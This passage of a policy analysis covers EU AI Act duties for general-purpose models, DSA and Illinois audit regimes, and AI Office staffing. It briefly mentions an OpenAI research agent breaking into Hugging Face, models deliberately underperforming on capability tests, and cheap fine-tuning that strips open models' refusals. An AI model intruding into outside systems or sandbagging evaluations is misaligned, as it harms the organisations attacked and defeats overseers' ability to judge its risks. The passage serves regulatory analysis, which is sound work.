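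They could avoid this by training a new model from scratch. Training on 20 trillion tokens would take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and keep the model in the lower tier, even though it would use about ten times as much computation as a 2-trillion-token update and might well produce a more capable model. The rule makes sense as a way to stop companies from splitting one large training run into several small ones, but in this case it gives developers a reason to use more computation than they need.

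The total leaves out computation that a model uses after release. Many models now "think" before they answer by generating long chains of reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that switching on this mode improved the smaller Apertus model's scores in mathematical reasoning by up to 20 points. The customer decides whether to use it, so the same model can be much more capable for one customer than for another, even though its training compute is unchanged.

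### Is Mistral Large 4 officially a systemic-risk model?

The Commission could answer this question by publishing the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list or any decision designating a model.

Unofficial lists are a poor substitute. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) names Mistral alongside Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but it covers both systemic-risk models and foundation models in general without separating them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the systemic-risk category, but this doesn't show whether Mistral's models belong there.

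Without the list, a hospital or bank that builds on Large 4 can't tell whether Mistral had to assess the model's systemic risks. Outside researchers can't point out that a company has failed to notify the Commission, because they don't know which companies have notified it. The Act lets the Commission withhold trade secrets from the list, but a model's name seems unlikely to be one.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that providers should estimate their total compute before they start a large training run, so Mistral would have known early where it stood relative to the compute threshold. A company that reserves 3,800 chips for two months can make this estimate in an afternoon.

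If Large 4 does pose systemic risk, Mistral's testing of it after the preview's release is a problem. Between the preview and the publication of the weights, Mistral had cybersecurity experts, vetted partners and state authorities test the model with reduced moderation and expanded hacking capabilities. This is good practice and resembles the external evaluation in the Code, which Mistral has signed. But anyone could already use the preview through Mistral's API, so the model was on the market from 6 October. Under the Code, the full risk assessment, including any external evaluation, should have been complete by then.

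With the AI Office's agreement, Mistral could have delivered its Model Report up to 15 business days late, by 27 October, the day it planned to release the weights. The extension does not apply to testing. Mistral would have done better to finish the outside tests before opening the preview, because customers could use the model's hacking abilities from the first day.

### What each developer owes

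The table compares three cases. The third is a firm that modifies someone else's model heavily enough to become a provider itself, assuming the modified model stays below the threshold.

| | Apertus 1.5 | Mistral Large 4, if it poses systemic risk | Firm that heavily modifies a smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Exempt as open source | Full documentation | Only on the modification |
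| Information for companies that build on the model | Exempt as open source | Full information | Only on the modification |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required | Required for the new data |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required | Required for the new data |
| Representative in the EU | Exempt as open source | Not needed, because Mistral is French | Needed only if the firm is outside the EU, with the same open-source exemption |
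| Safety evaluation and risk assessment | No duty | Required | No duty |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No duty under Chapter V | Required, within 2 to 15 days under the Code | No duty under Chapter V |
| Cybersecurity | No duty under Chapter V | Required | No duty under Chapter V |
| Outside checks | No duty | External evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | No duty |

The Apertus team does much more than it has to. It has published its training code, data recipes and intermediate versions of the model, as well as documentation that follows the EU template. Before releasing version 1.5, it tested the model by hand in nine areas of risk, including weapons of mass destruction, offensive cybersecurity and disinformation. These areas cover most of the risks the Code specifies, but not loss of control, which is the least urgent for a model of this size.

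None of this is binding on the team, though. If it skipped the weapons tests next time, it would not break any rule in Chapter V. If Apertus helped someone cause a serious incident, Article 55 would not require the team to tell the AI Office.

### The best summaries come from small developers

Developers can be compared directly on their public summaries of training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading these summaries, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* applies it to 64 of them. Each summary gets one grade for transparency and another for usefulness, for example to an author who wants to know whether a company used their books.

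| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |

Phi-4 has the worst grades, but it was released before August 2025, so Microsoft has until August 2027 to bring it into compliance. The top grades went mostly to small or public developers, such as Pleias and OpenLLM France.

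A lack of money therefore does not prevent better summaries. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists the main datasets and their licences, and describes how the team removed data from websites that had opted out. Apertus used only openly available data, so the team had few secrets to protect and less reason to fear lawsuits. A commercial developer that has scraped much of the web has more to lose from being specific.

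Mistral has become only slightly more transparent under the new rules. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave it zero points for disclosing how it acquires data and quoted the company's policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." In December 2025, four months after the duty began, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized Mistral for releasing its newest models without a meaningful summary. Mistral has since published one. The AI Accountability Lab's preliminary analysis still lists two Mistral coding models among 46 models that need a summary but don't have one. The list also includes models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

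### Firms that modify someone else's model

Most companies use an existing model as it is or fine-tune it on their own data, rather than training one from scratch. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* describes the organisation as the official international deployer of Apertus. Hosting a model that the Swiss team has already released does not make Public AI its provider.

Fine-tuning rarely makes a firm a provider either, because the limit is a third of the original training compute. For Apertus 1.5 70B, that is about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a medical software company fine-tuned the model on one billion tokens of clinical text, it would use 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP by the same formula. It could do this more than 5,000 times before reaching the limit.

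A Commission spokesperson defended the high limit in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, saying that companies making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". This is clearly right for documentation, since nobody would benefit if thousands of companies each wrote a technical file for a model they had barely changed.

The one-third limit is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the compute used for a modification doesn't measure its effect. The Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens, 13% of the original 15 trillion. This training and some further fine-tuning gave the model the ability to understand images and audio, an optional thinking mode and a context window four times as long. If another company had made the same changes, it would have stayed well under the limit and would not have become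 a provider.

Someone could also remove a model's safeguards using a tiny fraction of the compute limit. Mistral reports that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests across three sets of tests. But the weights are public, and fine-tuning on a few million tokens can be enough to make an open model stop refusing. The person who did this would have no obligations under Chapter V, so Mistral would have to allow for such modifications in its own risk assessment.

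If a firm does exceed a third, limiting its duties to the modification works well for paperwork but makes little sense when the model poses systemic risk. A dangerous ability could come from the original training and the new training combined, and the firm could not test one without the other.

### Why the open-source exemption ends at systemic risk

The Act exempts open-source models below the threshold from most documentation duties because publication already serves much of the same purpose. Anyone can inspect Apertus, so a confidential file at the AI Office would add little.

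According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, a developer loses the exemption by making money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as making money, unless the developer needs the data only for security and makes no commercial gain from it.

Apertus may have a small problem here. Its gated download on Hugging Face records that users accept a usage policy and lets the team send updates to companies that deploy the model. Sending updates can serve security, for instance when a new version fixes a flaw, but it isn't obvious that security is the only purpose. If the Commission decided that it wasn't, the team would lose little, since it already publishes the documents it would owe, but it would have to appoint a representative in the EU because Switzerland is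 not a member.

Mistral released Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows free commercial use (Mistral, 2025). Franzen expected Large 4 to come with a custom Mistral licence. If that licence requires businesses to pay, Large 4 does not qualify for the open-source exemption, however much compute Mistral used to train it.

Publishing a model doesn't replace the safety duties. Someone still has to test whether it can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers. A company that discovers a problem in a closed model can switch it off or add a filter, but it can't take back published weights, so an open release is a reason for more testing beforehand. The duty to protect weights from theft, however, has little point once the developer has given them away.

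### Relief for small companies

EU law treats a company as an SME if it has fewer than 250 employees and either an annual turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. Small mid-caps are the next size up, with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Mistral's science team alone has about 300 people, so it is too big to be an SME and may well be too big to be a small mid-cap.

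For providers of general-purpose models, the relief is modest:

- **The Act:** Recital 109 calls for simplified ways for SMEs to comply, and Article 56(5) says reporting commitments in a code of practice must reflect differences in size and capacity.
- **The training summary:** Providers must normally list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, as Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content* explains. SMEs can list the top 5%, or 1,000 domains if that is fewer.
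- **The Code:** SMEs and small mid-caps can ask the AI Office for support with testing. Under the general principle of proportionality in the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the effort that goes into assessing a risk should match the risk, but this depends on the model and not on the company.
- **The 2026 amendment:** It adds small mid-caps to the companies that the Act's support measures should focus on, as Osborne Clarke shows. The concrete benefits, such as simpler technical documentation, are mostly for makers of high-risk AI systems.

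None of this exempts a small company from the four duties in Article 55. Small model providers also get less protection from large fines than other SMEs. For most breaches of the Act, an SME's maximum fine is the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover, but Article 101, which covers general-purpose models, has no such rule. A model provider with a turnover of €40 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, more than a third of its annual revenue. If the SME rule applied, the maximum would be 3% of turnover, or €1.2 million. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to go that far, but the possibility may still worry a small company's investors.

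The safety duties sensibly have no size exemption, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The missing cap on fines looks more like an oversight, and Parliament and the Council could have fixed it this summer when they extended other relief to small mid-caps.

### Contesting a classification, or designating a smaller model

A provider that contests its classification must meet a demanding standard. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and show that the model is an exception "due to its specific characteristics". A model trained only on protein structures might qualify, though it might not count as general-purpose.

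Mistral would have a harder time with Large 4. It could point out that the best closed models are ahead, citing blind comparisons of coding work that it published itself, in which human graders preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 78% of the time. But Mistral also advertised the preview as one of the top five models in the world for cybersecurity on an independent index. The Commission could cite that claim against it, since cyber offence is one of the Code's four specified risks.

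One criterion for designating a model below the threshold is its reach, which Annex XIII presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Apertus is an unlikely candidate, since Xu and colleagues acknowledge that fully open models still trail others in capability. Large 4 would be a much stronger candidate if it turned out to have used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

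A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons, and again six months after each refusal. The Act gives no equivalent right to a provider whose model crossed the compute threshold, even if the model falls far behind the frontier. This will matter more over time, because a model that was among the best in 2024 may be unremarkable today while its provider still owes every duty.

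### What compliance costs

There seems to be no reliable public estimate of what Chapter V costs a model provider. The figures sometimes quoted come from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which drew on a study the Commission paid for and the think tank CEPS carried out with two consultancies. The researchers estimated how much staff time each requirement would take and multiplied it by labour costs. They estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. These figures tell us very little about general-purpose models, because legislators only added Chapter V later.

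As a rough estimate, if outside evaluators tested each of the four specified risks with a team of five for 20 business days, the work would take 400 working days and cost €400,000 at €1,000 a day. Internal testing, a Framework, a Model Report and better security might bring the total to €2 million. Mistral's 3,800 chips ran for about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost around €16 million at €3 an hour, so compliance would add about 12% to the cost of the training run. For a company that spends €1 billion on a run, the same €2 million would add 0.2%.

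These prices are assumptions, and security alone could cost far more than this estimate allows. The comparison also understates large companies' costs, because they test their models more thoroughly. But much of the cost is fixed, so it will always be a greater burden, relative to training costs, for whoever trains the cheapest model above the compute threshold.

### Does the threshold catch the right models?

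Critics object to the threshold for opposite reasons, one of which is that it burdens challengers. When legislators agreed on 10^25 FLOP in 2023, very few models exceeded it. Now a European company can reach it with chips that Mistral argues are a modest resource compared with those of the large American laboratories. Such a company has the same duties as OpenAI and spends proportionately more to meet them, even though it may be years behind the frontier.

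The other complaint is that the threshold misses capable models trained with little compute. DeepSeek-V3's training used about a third of the threshold, yet it was the base for R1, a reasoning model that rivalled OpenAI's best released model on many benchmarks in January 2025. Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute.

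Mistral's comparison of open models on the cybersecurity index offers more recent evidence against assuming that the model with the most training compute is the most dangerous. GLM-5.3 scored 36%, while GLM-5.3 Flash, whose name suggests it is the lighter version, scored 50%. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 57%, ahead of Large 4's 51%. Some of these differences may reflect how often each model refuses such tasks rather than its ability. Mistral notes that refusals are why GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score near zero on one of the index's tests.

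The second complaint is more serious. Unnecessary tests cost a company perhaps a few million euros, but a dangerous model that nobody had to test could do far more damage. Raising the threshold to help challengers would also make it more likely that a dangerous model is exempt from testing.

Compute still has the great advantage that a company knows the figure before it trains the model. A benchmark threshold could apply only once the model existed, and models can deliberately underperform on tests. It therefore makes sense to keep compute as the trigger for notification and rely on it less for everything after that.

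Under the Act as it stands, the Commission could publish a short set of tests for hacking, biology and autonomous work, and say what results would normally be enough to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. A company with an unremarkable model just above 10^25 FLOP could then leave the upper tier after a few weeks of testing. The AI Office could run the same tests on popular models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, especially open ones, which it can download without permission, and designate those that score too high as models with systemic risk.

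## Mandatory outside audits: the Digital Services Act and Illinois

The AI Act does not require companies to hire an auditor, however powerful their models are, but two other laws require large technology companies to do so. Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, have produced reports every year since 2024, so there is a record of how such a requirement works in practice. Illinois will require audits of the largest AI developers from 2028.

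### How a DSA audit works

The strictest DSA rules cover online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service complies with duties ranging from answering complaints promptly to assessing and reducing "systemic risks" such as illegal content and harm to children. The AI Act uses the same term, but its definition starts from what a model can do, while the DSA focuses on the effects of a service.

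The company chooses its own auditor, within limits. The audit firm must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It also needs proven expertise in risk management and the technical ability to audit algorithms.

In its comments on the draft law, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) wanted a full separation between auditing and consulting, because a firm might give good audit results to protect its consulting contracts. The final rule is narrower, so a firm can still sell a company unrelated services, such as tax advice, in the same year it audits that company.

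*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out how to perform the audits, requires the auditor to reach a conclusion on each duty and then give an overall opinion. Both the conclusions and the opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A positive conclusion requires "a reasonable level of assurance", an auditing term for strong evidence short of certainty. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

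Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires the auditor to recommend specific measures and a timetable if the overall opinion is not fully positive. The company then has a month to reply in an "audit implementation report". It can reject a recommendation but must explain why and describe what it will do instead. It sends both reports to the Commission and its national regulator, and publishes them, without confidential information, within three months of receiving the audit.

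### The results so far

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG audits some of the platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the system works, but anyone can check its figures against the published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
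| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on individual duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

The percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion.

The overall opinions look alarming but are not very informative, because a service gets a negative one if it fails a single duty. Suppose an auditor checks 50 duties and the service has a 6% chance of failing each. It would pass all 50 only about 5% of the time. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, although a missing translation counts as much as a failure to protect children.

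It is also hard to tell how much the platforms really improved. The second round included four new services, and one of them, the pornography site Stripchat, received the only fully positive opinion. Wikipedia's results show how much the method matters. In 2024, it was the only service without a negative conclusion. Its auditor, Holistic AI, found that the terms of use were missing in several official EU languages but considered this immaterial (The Signpost, 2024). In 2025, Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions, at 23%. Its auditor had judged whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each judgement once for every duty in the article, so a few strict judgements could produce a high percentage.

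Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. The costs of these audits do not appear to be public.

Not everyone complied on time. Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten (2026) note in *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX were missing from the second round. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that some third-round reports had still not appeared by 1 December 2026. In one that had, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row because the site again refused to check the age of all its visitors. Only the Commission can make a company change after an auditor publicly rejects its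 reasoning.

### What the auditors avoided

Researchers who read the reports mostly complain that the auditors were too cautious. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook used the wording of the law as its criteria, along with Meta's own definitions where they existed. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give legal interpretations. Meta, for example, defined "timely" complaint handling as within 72 hours. EY could check whether Facebook met that deadline, but not whether 72 hours was quick enough.

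Without a shared interpretation, auditors also apply different standards. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors of eight platforms assessed a rule on disclosing influencer advertising. The auditors interpreted the rule differently, and some checked more thoroughly than others, but they found all eight platforms compliant.

Auditors were most cautious about algorithms. Holznagel points out that EY, in its audit of YouTube, declined to give any opinion or assurance about how the platform's algorithms are designed, run and monitored. KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their audits. Yet recommendation algorithms are among the main sources of the risks the DSA is supposed to reduce.

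Auditors mostly checked procedure when they reviewed the platforms' risk assessments. For example, platforms must carry out an extra assessment before launching a feature that could critically affect their risks. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, found at least three audits in which the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. The auditors did not say whether a particular launch should have triggered an assessment, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

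Auditors also withheld conclusions when the Commission was investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the big audit firms, had advised its members to do this in many such cases because the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis for this in Article 37. The practice is also perverse, because an open investigation is a good reason to look more closely.

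FTI gave conclusions on duties under investigation when it audited X, which shows that auditors could choose to do so. It was also the only first-round auditor to give negative conclusions on managing systemic risks. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, partly because the Commission might later disagree with the auditor. For the second round, X hired BDO, a member of the European Contact Group, and BDO gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation.

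Albert asks whether this amounts to "audit capture". X ignored a critical auditor, FTI, and then replaced it with one likely to be more reserved, and nothing in the DSA prevented this. X's motive isn't public, and changing auditors can be healthy, which is why the DSA limits how long one firm can stay. But other audit firms will have noticed that FTI lost the contract.

### ChatGPT joins the largest search engines

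On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI has four months to comply, until the end of December or early January.

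The designation gives OpenAI duties that it does not have under the AI Act. The company must assess ChatGPT's systemic risks every year, reduce them, give qualified researchers access to data and pay for the audit. The risks listed in the DSA include effects on elections, fundamental rights, public health and children. Some of these are close to harmful manipulation, the risk for which OpenAI has set no tiers in its published Framework. An outside auditor may therefore examine OpenAI's work on political influence before anyone examines it under the Code.

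The first 19 services became subject to the duties in August 2023 and published their first audits in November 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would cover roughly calendar year 2027, and the public would see it in spring 2028.

The audit will cover ChatGPT as a service, not the models behind it. If a teenager in Spain asks ChatGPT about self-harm, the answer falls within the audit, and the auditor can ask for data on the model that produced it. If a criminal uses the same model through OpenAI's programming interface to attack a hospital, the attack doesn't involve the designated service. The research model that broke into Hugging Face was even further from the DSA's scope, because no ChatGPT user could reach it.

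Recital 118 of the AI Act presumes that a provider whose model is part of a designated service meets the corresponding AI Act duties by following the DSA's rules on risk, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. OpenAI could try to use this presumption to avoid duplicate work on election risks, for example. It would be a poor argument for skipping tests on hacking or loss of control, because those risks arise largely outside ChatGPT.

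The 2026 reports suggest another difficulty for audits of AI services: a company can assess a risk while saying little about its own AI. The Commission is investigating X over sexual images that its chatbot Grok allegedly generated without people's consent. Scott and Jahangir found that X's risk assessment discusses such images, but mostly as a risk from AI content made elsewhere. An auditor who checked only procedure could record that X had assessed the risk without asking, as a useful auditor would, why the assessment said so little about Grok.

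### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says this duty has "no analog in California or New York law".

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The compute threshold is ten times the AI Act's, so Mistral Large 4 would probably fall below it.

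From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Harmful manipulation is not on the list. The framework must also cover models that the company uses only internally, while the AI Act leaves unsettled whether its own rules cover such models.

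The company must then hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with this part of the law. The main rules are:

- **Independence:** Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The law has no limit on how many years an auditor can stay and no explicit ban on consulting work.
- **Competence:** The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by bringing in specialists.
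- **Access:** The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can insist that the auditor works on its premises and can restrict note-taking.
- **Report:** The auditor must say whether the company has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls in detail. The lead auditor signs the result.
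- **Publication:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The last of these rules is the weakest, because the officials who enforce the law have no clear right to see the full report. The company sends the redacted report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and if they ask for access, the company can still redact it. The company has to describe and justify what it removes. The AI Office is better placed, since it receives Model Reports almost entirely unredacted.

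The audit also does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different part of the law. An auditor would check whether the company's framework describes how to identify and respond to incidents, and whether the company follows the framework, but the law does not require the auditor to assess whether the company reported every required incident to the state.

A company that skips the audit risks a penalty of at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so reputation will probably matter more than the fine.

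California passed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York passed the RAISE Act in December. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the Illinois, California and New York laws very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. New York initially passed a similar requirement, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), but the law now in force doesn't include it.

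The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Critics quoted by Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, object that the law slows innovation and favours some companies over others. The revenue threshold addresses part of that complaint, because it spares start-ups the cost of an audit. But the two companies' support is a reason to ask how demanding the audits will be, especially since each company writes the framework that its auditor will use to judge it.

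### What each outsider checks

The table compares the two audits with the Code's external evaluation.

| | DSA audit | Illinois audit | External evaluation under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider checks | Whether a service meets its legal duties | Whether a developer follows its own framework and the law's transparency rules | What a model can do and whether its safeguards work |
| Who does it | An audit firm that the company chooses and pays | An auditor that the company chooses and pays | Qualified independent evaluators that the company chooses |
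| Standard | The DSA, often as the company interprets it | The law and the company's framework | No pass mark; the company compares the results with its own tiers |
| Timing | Every year | Every year from 2028 | Before the release of a systemic-risk model, with exceptions |
| Who sees the result | The Commission and national regulator in full, and the public with redactions | State officials and the public, both with redactions | The AI Office in the Model Report, and the public if the evaluators publish |
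| Maximum fine for skipping it | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million | None under the Code itself; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million if the omission breaches Article 55 |

Under all three, the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. Outside auditors judge its compliance, and outside evaluators supply evidence for its decision.

### Should the AI Act require an audit?

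The case for an audit is that it would let someone check the parts of a company's account that nobody can check now. For example, OpenAI's deadline for reporting the Hugging Face breach depended on when its staff realised that their agents were responsible. OpenAI gives the date as 20 July, which may well be right, but only its internal messages and logs can confirm it. An auditor would see those records, unlike an external evaluator who tests the model.

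An audit could also cover decisions that produce no Model Report. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not have to tell the AI Office why. An auditor could read the internal record and check whether the company had applied its own criteria and whether employees kept using the model.

A statutory duty would also bind companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta. It would give the auditor a right of access. Without that right, METR could compare Anthropic's public and private risk reports only because Anthropic agreed to share the private one.

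The DSA auditors were timid, but their audits still forced companies to reveal how they interpret the law. Before the audits were published, few people outside Meta could have known that Facebook counted users as "frequent" offenders once they had seven infringements in a year. It would be just as useful to know what OpenAI considers a "serious incident".

The main objection is that an audit of vague duties tends to become box-ticking. The Code repeatedly uses words like "appropriate" and "adequate", and companies set their own risk tiers. An auditor who took EY's approach to Facebook would record that a provider had documented a safety margin, without checking whether the margin was large enough. Albert warns that even a critical audit like FTI's could rely too much on paperwork. A positive opinion could then do harm, because the company would show it to customers and regulators as evidence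 of safety.

A disclaimer of opinion on algorithms would also weaken an audit more under the AI Act than under the DSA. An auditor of YouTube who gives no opinion on the recommendation system can still examine complaint handling and advertising. At an AI company, nearly all the risk that Chapter V covers comes from the model. An audit could therefore supplement external evaluation but not replace it.

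Auditors of AI models might also depend more on their clients than DSA auditors do. The DSA's audit duty covers 28 services, and the Big Four have thousands of other clients. Far fewer companies make systemic-risk models, so a specialist auditor that lost one of them could lose a large part of its income. Such a firm would see X's change of auditor as a serious warning.

Critics can also object that audits are slow and duplicate other work. Companies can release several models in a year, so a yearly report would often describe older ones, although a company's procedures change more slowly than its models. The burden is a stronger objection. By 2028, OpenAI will probably need one audit of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act and another under the Illinois law, which accepts only federal rules as a substitute for its own. A third audit would also draw on the few people who understand these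 models well enough to do one.

These objections are strong enough to rule out copying Article 37 into the AI Act. They are weaker against an audit limited to factual questions, because the DSA auditors did their best work when checking facts. X told FTI that it had a separate assessment of risks from its use of data, and FTI reported that X failed to produce it. FTI could discover that without deciding what "diligent" risk assessment means. An auditor of an AI provider could similarly check whether the provider ran the tests in its Model Report, whether its incident log is complete and whether the person who approved a release had seen the test results.

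The Commission should also choose the auditor, so that a company can't replace one whose findings it dislikes. The 2026 amendment already lets the AI Office appoint outside auditors when it supervises certain AI systems, and Parliament and the Council could extend that power to models. A levy on providers could fund the audits. The Commission already charges the largest platforms for supervision under the DSA, and the fees for its work in 2025 totaled €58.2 million, according to Euronews. The law should state that an open investigation doesn't excuse the auditor from reaching a conclusion, since the Commission may soon be investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

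Until then, the Commission could use the Illinois audits. The Illinois law requires companies to keep an unredacted copy of each report, and Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents it needs to assess compliance. From 2028, it could ask OpenAI or Anthropic for the unredacted report where it is relevant to their duties in Europe. The Commission would then see more of the audit than the Illinois attorney general may be able to.

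## Auditing capacity: the AI Office and the supply of evaluators

Audits and any serious use of the Commission's existing power to test models require people who understand both frontier models and a field such as virology or network security. Such people are scarce, and AI companies pay them far more than a regulator can. The AI Office has a few dozen, and the independent organisations that test models for the companies draw on the same small group.

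### The AI Office's staff

Reports differ slightly on the size of the unit that oversees the most advanced models. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put it at 36 people in July 2026. The same week, a Commission official told Soares that the safety unit had 38. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen had earlier told the European Parliament that it had over 40, most with technical backgrounds. The official's figure is the most useful because it came with a breakdown of the whole office, which had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 people in regulation and compliance.

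Only about half of the AI Office therefore works in the two enforcement units. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists the other four units, which deal with robotics, innovation policy, health, and AI for "societal good". Headlines that count the whole office as available to supervise OpenAI overstate its capacity by a factor of two or more.

| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff working on the AI Act |
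|---|---|---|
| February 2024 (plan) | About 100 | Not specified |
| Around the end of 2024 | About 85 | About 30 |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | Not specified |
| July 2026 | 145 | 72, including 38 in AI safety |

Euronews reported that the Commission planned to recruit 80 people and transfer 20 from within, without extra money in the EU's budget for 2021 to 2027. The figures for the end of 2024 come from an article in the European Business Review that called the office "massively understaffed". Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* supplied the 2025 figure and reported that the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of that year. That would have brought the total to at least 160, but the office had 145 seven months after the deadline.

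More posts may follow in 2027. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed 38 additional staff, and they depended on the EU's 2027 budget, although *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) presented them as already joining the office. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis) reports that the Commission has advertised contract posts and expects about 40 to become available across the two enforcement units during 2027.

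A document from the Council of the EU explains the number. The Digital Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems, such as chatbots whose developer also made the underlying model. The document estimates that this work needs 53 full-time posts. The Commission would fill 15 of them by moving existing staff, which leaves 38 for new hires. The new hires would therefore mostly cover the new work on AI systems, and the team that reads OpenAI's Model Reports might gain little. There will be some overlap, since an official who understands ChatGPT also knows something about the model behind it.

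### Why the office hires slowly

Pay is the obvious problem. Transformer found that the AI Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered about $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, so this is good money in most European professions, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year.

Commission staff must also be EU citizens, and the Commission faces informal pressure to balance nationalities across the 27 member states. Recruitment takes several months, during which good candidates accept other jobs. At least two people left the AI Office for the UK AI Security Institute in 2025.

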